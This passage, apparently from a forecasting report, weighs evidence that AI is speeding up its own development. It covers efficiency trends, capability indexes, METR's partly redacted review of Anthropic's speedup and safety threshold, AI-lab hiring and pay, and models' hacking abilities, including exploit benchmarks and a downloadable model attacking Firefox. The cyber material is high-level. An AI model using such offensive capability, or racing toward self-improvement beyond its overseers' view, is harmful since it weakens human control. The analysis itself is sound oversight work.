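### What each forecast predicts

Under the amplification-first forecast, halving times will keep getting shorter. Under the broad-advance forecast, efficiency should improve at about its historical rate, with much of the progress coming from more chips and from data on many kinds of work. Under the bottleneck forecast, efficiency gains should depend mainly on computing power for experiments, so adding agents would change little, and progress would slow if the chip supply grew more slowly. The other-capability-first forecast implies no clear trend in efficiency, since a model could become much better at hacking just by practicing hacking tasks.

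Algorithmic efficiency would support amplification-first if it rose faster than human staff and experimental computing can explain. A shorter halving time alone isn't enough, because companies have been adding people and chips very rapidly. Suppose a company's combined inputs and its efficiency have both tripled every year, and efficiency then rises ninefold in a year. That would be no surprise if inputs had also risen ninefold, but if they only tripled again, something else has doubled the pace of improvement. The cause could be AI labour or a lucky discovery on the scale of the transformer, but luck becomes a poor explanation if the same thing happens for three years.

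Steady efficiency growth could also be evidence of an amplification-first trajectory. If a chip shortage and a hiring freeze nearly stopped the growth of inputs, but efficiency still tripled every year, AI would probably be doing what the extra people and chips used to do.

Outsiders can't yet make this comparison. Epoch AI's range for the annual gain, 2 to 50 times, includes both a threefold and a ninefold gain, so a doubling of the pace could go unnoticed. A company could do much better by keeping one test secret and recording every few months how much computation its current methods need to reach the same score. It would have to do this at several model sizes to separate new discoveries from old ones that help more at larger scale.

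### Copying, tuning and secrecy

Public efficiency figures can also rise for reasons unrelated to research. One is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's abilities using 3% of the training computation. Estimates usually include only the small model's training, so a distilled model like this one looks like a thirtyfold improvement in algorithms. For the same reason, a company that trains on a rival's outputs can appear to have excellent researchers.

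Tuning a model for a benchmark inflates the figures too. Even without tuning, results depend on the choice of test. In Patel and Han's experiment, the Pile, a 2020 dataset, did much worse than its 2019 predecessor. The Pile contains scientific papers, code and legal opinions, which probably help little with the fairly easy English questions in the test. A coding test might have ranked the two datasets differently.

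Leading companies seldom disclose the most relevant data, which is how much computation they use, especially for post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning and has produced many recent gains. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought gains equivalent to about a tenfold increase in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests, but there is too little public data to estimate a trend. Anthropic has given an informal estimate of a threefold yearly gain for post-training, without explaining it. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies share sensitive metrics only with auditors or selected officials, and that governments could publish totals for the whole industry. These totals would protect trade secrets but could hide an acceleration at a single company.

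Reducing the computation needed for an existing ability is different from creating a new one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 and scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but larger models had already reached such scores. MIRI's 60-fold figure measures this kind of catching up. Distillation can't take a company beyond its best existing model, because it needs a better model to copy. An amplification-first trajectory requires research that extends what the best models can do, which may not happen even if efficiency at reproducing last year's abilities doubles every two months.

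## Whether capability growth has sped up and whether AI is the cause

The most direct test of the amplification claim is whether the best models' abilities are growing faster than before and, if so, whether AI is the reason. Most attempts to measure this use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which also uses internal benchmarks, so the two indexes' scores aren't directly comparable.

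### One scale from many benchmarks

A benchmark that could rank the models of 2023 is usually too easy for those of 2026, so a single test rarely shows how the pace changed in between. The ECI gets around this by linking tests through the models that have taken several of them. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and chooses the values that together best fit all the known scores:

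expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here a sets how steeply scores on a particular benchmark rise with capability. If a is 0.1 for both an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and a hard one with a difficulty of 160, a model with a capability of 145 should score about 82% on the easy benchmark and 18% on the hard one. A model ten points better should score about 92% and 38%. The gain on the easy benchmark is about half the gain on the hard one, even though both correspond to the same ten-point increase on the index.

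The S-shaped curve is an assumption about how difficulty varies within a benchmark. If the last few questions are much harder than the curve implies, a model that goes from 90% to 95% has improved more than the index shows. A different curve could make the same scores look like faster or slower progress.

### Where to put the bend

To look for a speedup, analysts can compare a straight line through the scores with one that bends at some date:

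score = s + g₁ × t + (g₂ − g₁) × (time since the bend)

The starting score is s, t is the time since the start, and the last term is zero before the bend. The score grows by g₁ points a year before the bend and g₂ afterwards, so the speedup is g₂ ÷ g₁. The result can depend heavily on where the analyst puts the bend. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published the results for different choices:

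| Bend placed at the release of | Growth before | Growth after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 points a year | 1.86x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 points a year | 67.4 points a year | 4.28x |

Both lines climb about 11 points after the bend, the first in about four and a half months and the second in two. If Mythos Preview had come out two months later with the same score, the second speedup would have been only about 2.1 instead of 4.28, so the higher figure mostly reflects one jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted that jump into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, which would raise Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 87. That is above METR's upper limit of 55 hours, though METR's tasks are too short to measure such a long horizon reliably.

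At first, a single jump looks much like a lasting change in the growth rate. If capability grows by 15 points a year and one unusually good model adds 8 more, the total gain after a year is 23 points, about 1.5 times the usual amount. After two years it is 38 points, or 1.3 times, and the ratio keeps falling towards 1. If the growth rate had doubled, the ratio would stay at 2. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos. However, adding recent unreleased models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9, when it should have fallen after a single jump.

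Growth had also sped up once before, when AI could hardly have been the cause. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of progress, using data from 2023 onwards, and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizons, showed strong evidence of a speedup. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models described the data best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

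Epoch AI dates the speedup in its capability index to April 2024. Researchers were still copying short snippets of code from chatbots then, so new training methods explain the change far better than automated research does. A large speedup in capability growth therefore doesn't by itself show that AI is amplifying its own development.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about the more recent speedup is the assessment METR published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

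Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks and draws on redacted evidence as well as the AECI.

| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x; 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised it |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9x (95% interval: 1.5x to 2.8x) |
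| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Main index, with models from all developers | 1.4x |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from varying the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and METR thought most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The benchmark scores are compatible with a speedup of only 10%, so confidence in a doubling has to come from the other evidence.

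METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the combined figure misleading. Anthropic might also have been catching up with its rivals, in which case its rate of improvement could double without the industry's best models improving twice as fast.

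METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers reported "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding would be strong evidence against the bottleneck forecast if outsiders could examine the analysis behind it, but Anthropic redacted that analysis.

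### Did AI cause the speedup?

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup by October 2026. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate without AI. AI then multiplies the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. The table repeats this calculation for other values:

| Current pace compared with the old rate | AI's multiplier if it caused 50% of the increase | AI's multiplier if it caused 80% |
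|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.1x | 1.2x |
| 2x | 1.3x | 1.7x |
| 3x | 1.5x | 2.1x |

METR's central estimate surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one. But METR said that by the end of the assessment, a speedup of 1.3 times would not have surprised it, so Greenblatt's forecast could still be about right.

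Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure. The public argument is that growth sped up, faster growth in training computation doesn't explain it, and AI took over more of the research at about the same time. Even if all of this is true, something else could have caused the speedup.

METR was confident about training computation, but experiments also use chips. Anthropic spent more than twice as much on computing in the third quarter of 2026 as it did in an average quarter in the first half of the year. If much of the increase went to experiments, researchers could have made faster progress without more help from AI. The increase came too late to explain the original speedup, but it could have helped sustain it.

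The timing is also a problem for the claim that AI caused the speedup. METR's comparison puts the change in October 2025, but Anthropic's index has Claude leading less than 1% of the company's research in February 2026. Agents can speed up research they don't lead, but they probably didn't double the pace of a whole company that early. METR agreed that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's August risk report likewise attributed the 2025 speedup to other factors but said AI had been a key reason the faster trends continued.

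If AI's main effect was to keep growth from slowing down again, measuring that effect requires an estimate of what growth would have been without AI. That estimate depends most on reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning's contribution was already fading in 2026, which *METR Time Horizons* describes as possible, something else must have kept Anthropic's growth high, and AI is a good candidate. If it was not yet fading, AI's contribution could be much smaller. The same post discusses Toby Ord's view that recent progress came mainly from letting models compute for longer before they answer. If so, growth should soon return to its pre-2024 rate, but Anthropic's hasn't so far.

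Hiring is another possible cause, and one researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. Another said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more ideas. By Redwood Research's formula, staff working twice as fast would raise the pace of progress by about 30%, and having twice as many staff would usually help less. Hiring alone could therefore explain a doubling of the pace only if Anthropic's research staff had grown enormously faster than before, though it could explain a good part of a 1.3-fold speedup.

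Tuning to benchmarks could explain the result only if such tuning increased after October 2025. Revenue is a partial check, since customers pay for more than test scores. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of the year. But a company can grow by taking customers from its rivals. Todd therefore suggests watching whether Anthropic can keep growing about tenfold a year once it has most of the market, which would mean the whole industry was growing faster.

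An unusually slow baseline would inflate the speedup even if nothing changed later. If Anthropic's normal pace was a quarter faster than its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, the speedup would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. METR acknowledged this possibility.

Given these explanations, AI's share could be well below 80%, though they don't show that it is. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. The company could get better evidence by giving each new internal model to some randomly chosen teams a month early and comparing how much useful research they and the other teams produced. This would miss effects that take longer than a month or spread between teams, but it would separate AI's contribution from that of hiring, new chips and new training methods.

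### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI alone had doubled the pace of progress, it would have had to speed up researchers by much more than two. Cotra estimates by how much, with reasoning similar to Redwood Research's. If the computing power used to train models grows as before, software has to provide the whole increase:

w × x + (1 − w) = 2

Here w is the share of past progress that came from software, and x is how many times faster software has to improve. x is 3 if w is a half and 2.5 if w is two thirds. Cotra's range is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

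If labour and experimental computing matter equally to software research, and experimental computing doesn't speed up, making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour, the square of the speedup. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the increase in labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about 10 times as fast, though she considers much higher or lower values plausible.

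In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. This agrees with Cotra's estimate but only weakly supports it, because staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

Amdahl's law is another reason for caution, because a tenfold gain is possible only if at most a tenth of a researcher's original work stays at its old speed. In August, Claude collaborated on or led just over 90% of Anthropic's research, but people still closely directed most of that work, so a tenfold gain would have been very hard to achieve. October's models were better, but unless they changed the work dramatically, either the tenfold estimate is too high or AI caused less than a doubling.

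### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. An earlier version described it as two years' worth of 2018 to 2024 progress in one year. The current version, which Zinner quotes, requires as much progress in one year as in "two years at baseline". Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even more acceleration if it continues. Anthropic can also cross the threshold if it expects such a doubling but has not yet observed one.

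Whether the rate of progress has doubled depends heavily on the baseline. Including the slower years before April 2024 makes a doubling easier to reach, since growth had already sped up for reasons that had little to do with AI. The current policy is stricter because it uses the fastest earlier period. Even so, METR's central estimates are that progress is about 2 times as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. People who agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

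The positions also changed quickly during 2026:

| Date | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI has sped up research significantly, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| 2 November | Anthropic's amended prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review | Anthropic had plausibly crossed it by 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra | Anthropic appears to have crossed it already |
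| 9 November | Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet it, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic's second amendment | It has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models |

The private version of the August risk report was less definite than the public one. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a factor above 2 plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. It wrote that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two".

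METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Most relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic also leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. Cotra's conclusion does not contradict theirs, because she judged the evidence up to October. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

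Anthropic's decision of 10 November goes further than METR's findings because it relies on forecasts. A safety policy has good reason to use forecasts, because a model's benchmark scores reflect how well research went months earlier, and a company that waits for a clear trend may act too late. In its first prospectus, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. But relying on forecasts makes the decision weak evidence for the amplification claim. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't name the future models or give the size or timing of the expected acceleration.

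### What outsiders cannot check

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These would help distinguish AI's contribution from other causes. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the dispute.

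Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it was hard to say exactly by how much.

METR also relied on records of the unreleased models and did not test them. Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to them, so outsiders have no independent measurements of the models that did most to make the speedup look lasting. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. That check could have shown whether capabilities research was getting a larger share, which is another possible explanation for the faster pace.

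Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate the speedup. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published. Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Evidence of rapid acceleration could therefore attract investors, but it could also alarm regulators and help competitors. Crossing the threshold is also inconvenient, because the policy then calls for measures such as recording critical development work and using AI to look for threats from staff and other AI systems.

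METR disclosed that it had to consider its own future access when it criticised the redactions. One team member had also discussed a job with Anthropic and later declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. However, METR had criticised Anthropic's earlier risk report, and its team had not expected a substantial speedup. Its conclusion therefore deserves more weight than the same claim from Anthropic, but it can't replace the missing evidence.

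Outsiders can check part of the result later if Anthropic releases models as capable as the ones in METR's data. Epoch AI could then test those models itself to see whether they continue the steeper trend. The comparison would come months after the research that produced the models, and it would exclude any model Anthropic kept for internal use.

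## Whom AI companies hire

AI companies can have reason to keep hiring researchers for most of the way to full automation, because people can become more valuable as AI takes over the work around them. Anthropic's hiring therefore doesn't contradict its account of its own automation. The company grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Over roughly the same period, the share of its code written by Claude rose from a few percent to over 90%.

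### Why partial automation can raise hiring and pay

Many jobs can't be divided into separate tasks, so having AI do 80% of the tasks doesn't necessarily mean a company needs only 20% of the staff. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, aleximas points out that a cook who follows only most of a recipe is useless, as is a programmer whose code only partly works. Economists call such tasks complements, because doing one of them well makes it more worthwhile to do the others well. Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, multiplies the quality of every task together, so a single task with a quality of zero makes the result zero.

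*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to automation. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A researcher has nine days for a project with three steps: choosing an experiment, coding it and analysing the result. Each day spent on a step adds ten percentage points to the chance of getting it right. The project succeeds only if all three steps are right, and success is worth $10 million. If AI takes over a step, it has a 30% chance of getting it right, the same as a person who spends three days on it.

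| Steps AI does | Researcher's days per remaining step | Chance of success | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% | $270,000 |
| Coding | 4.5 | 0.3 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 6.1% | $610,000 |
| Coding and analysis | 9 | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 8.1% | $810,000 |
| All three | None | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% | $270,000 |

With AI doing two of the steps, the project is worth three times as much, even though AI does them no better than the researcher did. If AI can't choose experiments at all, the project is worth nothing without the researcher, so the company could pay up to $810,000 for those nine days. It would also want more researchers, as long as it had chips for their projects.

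AI was good enough to take over coding at 30%, but to take over the last step, choosing experiments, it has to beat a person who now spends all nine days on it and chooses correctly 90% of the time. The researcher's pay could start falling well before AI reaches that level. If AI chose correctly 60% of the time, it would earn $540,000 by itself and the researcher would add only $270,000, no more than before any automation. Falling pay for people who choose experiments could therefore give an earlier warning than falling headcount.

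Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual measures of job risk, which average how exposed a job's tasks are to AI, overstate job losses when tasks are complements. They also find that a company may automate several tasks at once even if AI improves smoothly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) adds that passing work between people and AI takes extra effort, which is another reason for sudden changes. If AI does the steps before and after a person's task, automating that task also removes two hand-offs. Research headcount could therefore hold up for years and then drop quickly, with little warning in the earlier trend.

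Wages across a whole economy may follow a similar path. In the model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages rise at first as automation makes the economy more productive, then fall as it displaces more labour, and collapse as the economy approaches full automation. Wages can rise indefinitely only if there are always enough harder tasks that machines can't yet do, like the "expanding pie" that some of CSET's workshop participants had in mind.

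### What each forecast predicts

AI is best at carrying out well-specified work, which is also what companies tend to give new engineers. If the amplification-first forecast is right, the number of junior engineering jobs should fall first. Pay should rise for people with research taste, and companies should move staff into reviewing AI's output as it becomes too much for current reviewers to check. Research headcount should fall only when AI can also choose goals and check results, and by then progress should already have sped up.

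Junior hiring may not follow this pattern. Agents might let a new graduate do work that used to require five years' experience. A company may also hire juniors because it will need experienced researchers later, but this reason weakens if managers expect to automate research within two years. A fall in junior hiring could therefore reflect what managers expect of AI more than what it can do now.

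The bottleneck forecast predicts nearly the same sequence. If chips limit the number of experiments, extra researchers would have none to run, so research headcount could level off or fall without any acceleration. Companies would still pay highly for research taste, because choosing the right experiment saves chips.

Under the broad-advance forecast, junior jobs in accounting and law should shrink at about the same time as those in software. AI companies would mostly hire people to sell AI and help customers use it, and their research teams would grow along with the business. The other-capability-first forecast makes no clear prediction about research jobs.

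### Research staff and everyone else

Anthropic's workforce grew about 2.7-fold a year between the end of 2024 and September 2026. It grew faster in an earlier year, from 85 people to 300, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*. But percentage growth usually slows as a company gets bigger, and Anthropic now adds far more people each year than it did then.

The larger problem is that these totals include all employees. Chan and colleagues recommend a headcount metric that counts AI researchers by team and seniority and excludes legal, marketing and business staff, as well as anyone who builds products on top of existing models. If a company goes from 400 researchers and 600 other employees to 360 researchers and 2,140 others, its total headcount rises by 150% while its research staff shrinks by 10%.

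OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Fortune (2026) summarised in March. The new posts were in product development, engineering, research and sales. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026) explains that they included specialists in "technical ambassadorship", who help businesses use OpenAI's tools. A company with more customers would need more of these specialists under any of the forecasts.

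Vacancies should change sooner than headcount, since a company can stop advertising jobs long before it lays anyone off. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), an unofficial tracker of OpenAI's job board, counted 749 open posts on 21 August. The ten that had been open longest were all for engineers or researchers, and five of them were for software engineers. That suggests OpenAI still wanted programmers, but some of these advertisements had been up for about three years and may be standing calls for applicants rather than single vacancies. The count also doesn't separate junior posts from senior ones, and the predicted sequence depends on that distinction.

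OpenAI's description of its research fits the O-ring model. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated research intern, it said people still set research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. If those tasks multiply the value of everything the agents do, OpenAI has good reason to keep hiring people who do them well.

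Google DeepMind is harder to follow, because its parent company, Alphabet, gives investors a single headcount that also covers advertising and cloud computing.

Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders could estimate research headcount from sources such as LinkedIn, but such estimates may be too rough. Palazzolo's (2026) organisation chart *Anthropic*, last updated in May, put the company's staff at around 3,000. If staff numbers had grown steadily between the two totals in the filing, the company would have had about 3,650 by then. Either hiring sped up sharply over the summer or the outside count was nearly a fifth too low. An error that large could hide the start of a decline in research staff.

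### What researchers earn

Pay has risen faster than headcount. Anthropic's personnel expenses were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, up 486% from a year earlier. If headcount grew 2.7-fold over that year, the cost per person roughly doubled. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) puts the cost at over $100,000 per person per month. OpenAI's British arm had an average of 110 staff in 2025 and spent about £2.3 million on each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*).

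Stock-based pay accounted for $1.9 billion of Anthropic's $2.6 billion increase, and cash pay for $510 million. Anthropic attributed both to headcount growth, but a fast-rising share value can also make the same job look much better paid. The averages also include sales staff, so they can't show whether the premium for research taste has grown.

Offers to individual researchers are closer to what the O-ring model describes. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, although Meta disputed how common such offers were. Automation is a poor explanation for offers that early, since Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research eight months later, by Anthropic's own index. A simpler explanation is the size of computing budgets. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, so a researcher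 who could get 2% more out of it would be worth $100 million a year, even without help from AI. Rival companies were also bidding for the same few people.

A change in the spread of pay within a research team would be more informative. Chan and colleagues suggest that a widening gap in researchers' performance, which salaries or computing budgets might reveal, could mean that AI tools greatly help those who use them well. But companies rarely publish salaries by team, and one expensive hire could also create a large gap in pay.

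### Entry-level jobs in the wider economy

Studies of ordinary software jobs have larger samples. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records covering millions of American workers. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its peak in late 2022, while employment of more experienced developers held steady or grew. Across all the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, even after the researchers controlled for company-wide shocks.

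*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, by Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum, found a similar pattern that year in data from about 285,000 American companies. Junior employment fell at companies that adopted generative AI compared with companies that didn't, mostly because the adopters hired fewer people rather than dismissing more.

By contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found effects on earnings and hours close to zero in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), which linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, to official records. The studies can all be right, because the Danish one mainly shows what happened to people who already had jobs, while slower hiring hurts people who don't have one yet.

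Interest rates are the main rival explanation for the American decline. The Federal Reserve raised its rate from near zero to over 5% in 2022 and 2023, just after technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and around the time ChatGPT came out. Companies that need to save money often stop hiring graduates first. Controlling for company-wide shocks removes part of this effect, but it doesn't account for the possibility that higher rates may have made companies cut software projects more than other work.

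Even if AI caused the whole decline, that would be only weak evidence about the ordering claim, since AI learns coding early in every forecast. Employment also fell among young customer service workers in the American payroll data, which slightly favours the broad-advance forecast. A better test would compare junior research posts at AI companies with junior posts in occupations that are equally exposed to AI but don't contribute to building it.

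### Other reasons to hire

AI companies have so far had little need to save money on staff. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, enough to cover personnel costs at the early 2026 rate for about twenty years. A company this rich might keep researchers it barely needs, if only to stop a rival from hiring them. If its funding ran out, it might cut research staff even if AI had not replaced them.

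Customers create jobs too. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. This doesn't necessarily reflect automation, because a company can reach such figures just by selling something in very high demand. Nvidia, for example, earns $7.2 million per employee from selling chips, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026).

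Job titles don't reliably show what work people do. Anthropic and OpenAI both use "member of technical staff" for researchers and engineers. Someone with that title may have written code in 2024 and reviewed agents' code in 2026 without being counted as a new reviewer. A company could also rename its junior engineers "agent supervisors" and appear to have stopped hiring juniors.

### When headcount becomes informative

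For now, rising headcount barely helps distinguish the three forecasts (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). Amplification-first predicts it until AI masters the last few research tasks, broad-advance predicts it throughout, and the bottleneck forecast allows it while companies are still adding chips. Anthropic's growth to 5,300 people is therefore little evidence against amplification-first.

Fewer junior research posts and higher pay for research taste would be better evidence that AI is taking over research, but they would do little to distinguish amplification-first from the bottleneck forecast. A fall in the number of researchers could help distinguish them when considered alongside the pace of progress. If a well-funded company cut its research staff by a third while its research computing grew as before and its models improved faster than ever, amplification-first would be by far the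 best explanation. If the pace of improvement stayed steady after the same cut, the bottleneck forecast would fit better.

Layoffs of researchers would be a late sign of acceleration, because a company has little reason to let researchers go until AI can do nearly everything they do. Contracts, share awards and the need for human oversight would delay the cuts further. Measurements of the models should show the acceleration months earlier. A quarterly count of new research hires by seniority would give more warning, and human resources departments already have the records to produce one.

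## Progress and economic effects outside AI research

Evidence from outside AI research can refute the amplification-first forecast. The forecast has the order wrong if AI surpasses the best people at hacking or persuasion before it surpasses the best researchers. Even if the order is right, the predicted amplification has failed if other fields keep their old pace for years after AI surpasses the best researchers.

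### What a fair comparison needs

To test the order in which AI overtakes human experts across power-relevant fields, we need the date it first outperformed strong experts in each one. Those experts should be experienced professionals with enough time and the same tools as the AI. Both should do the whole job, because AI may master the part that is easiest to score years before the rest.

Scores on a common index don't supply these dates. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 170 points for mathematics and 164 for software engineering on specialised versions of the ECI. These scores rank models against one another, but nobody knows what a good mathematician or programmer would score.

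The GDPx benchmark comes closer because it tests AI research alongside ten other fields, including cybersecurity, biology and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 tasks, or about 19 per field. If a model passed half of 19 tasks, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points, too wide to detect a narrow lead.

Even in AI research, the date when AI matches experts is uncertain. If Claude Opus 5.5's 2.3-fold advantage in TasteVal came from doubling every three months, the best models matched the experts three to four months before it, around the middle of 2026. That date applies only to designing experiments, and AI still appears to be behind in choosing research goals.

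### Hacking

To break into a program, an attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on how well Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, can do both.

Mythos Preview was clearly better at writing exploits. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview completed one of these, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. Later in the year GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench,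 according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The benchmark tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine.

The improvement in finding flaws is less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools.

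Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw. This is the closest thing to a comparison with experts, and it puts AI at their level by spring 2026. If Mythos was only a small practical improvement over earlier models, as Epoch AI suspects, AI reached about this level even earlier, which would strengthen the case that hacking came first.

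An attacker who wants lasting power must do more than find flaws and write exploits. They must also choose targets, stay hidden and adapt when defenders respond. The ability to find and exploit flaws is also spreading quickly. In a controlled test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, hacked six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, working out the attacks from patches that had not yet reached users. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that the best downloadable models are only six to seven months behind the leading ones in cybersecurity. That makes it harder for one company to keep a decisive lead, but it gives many more people the means to attack.

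### Mathematics

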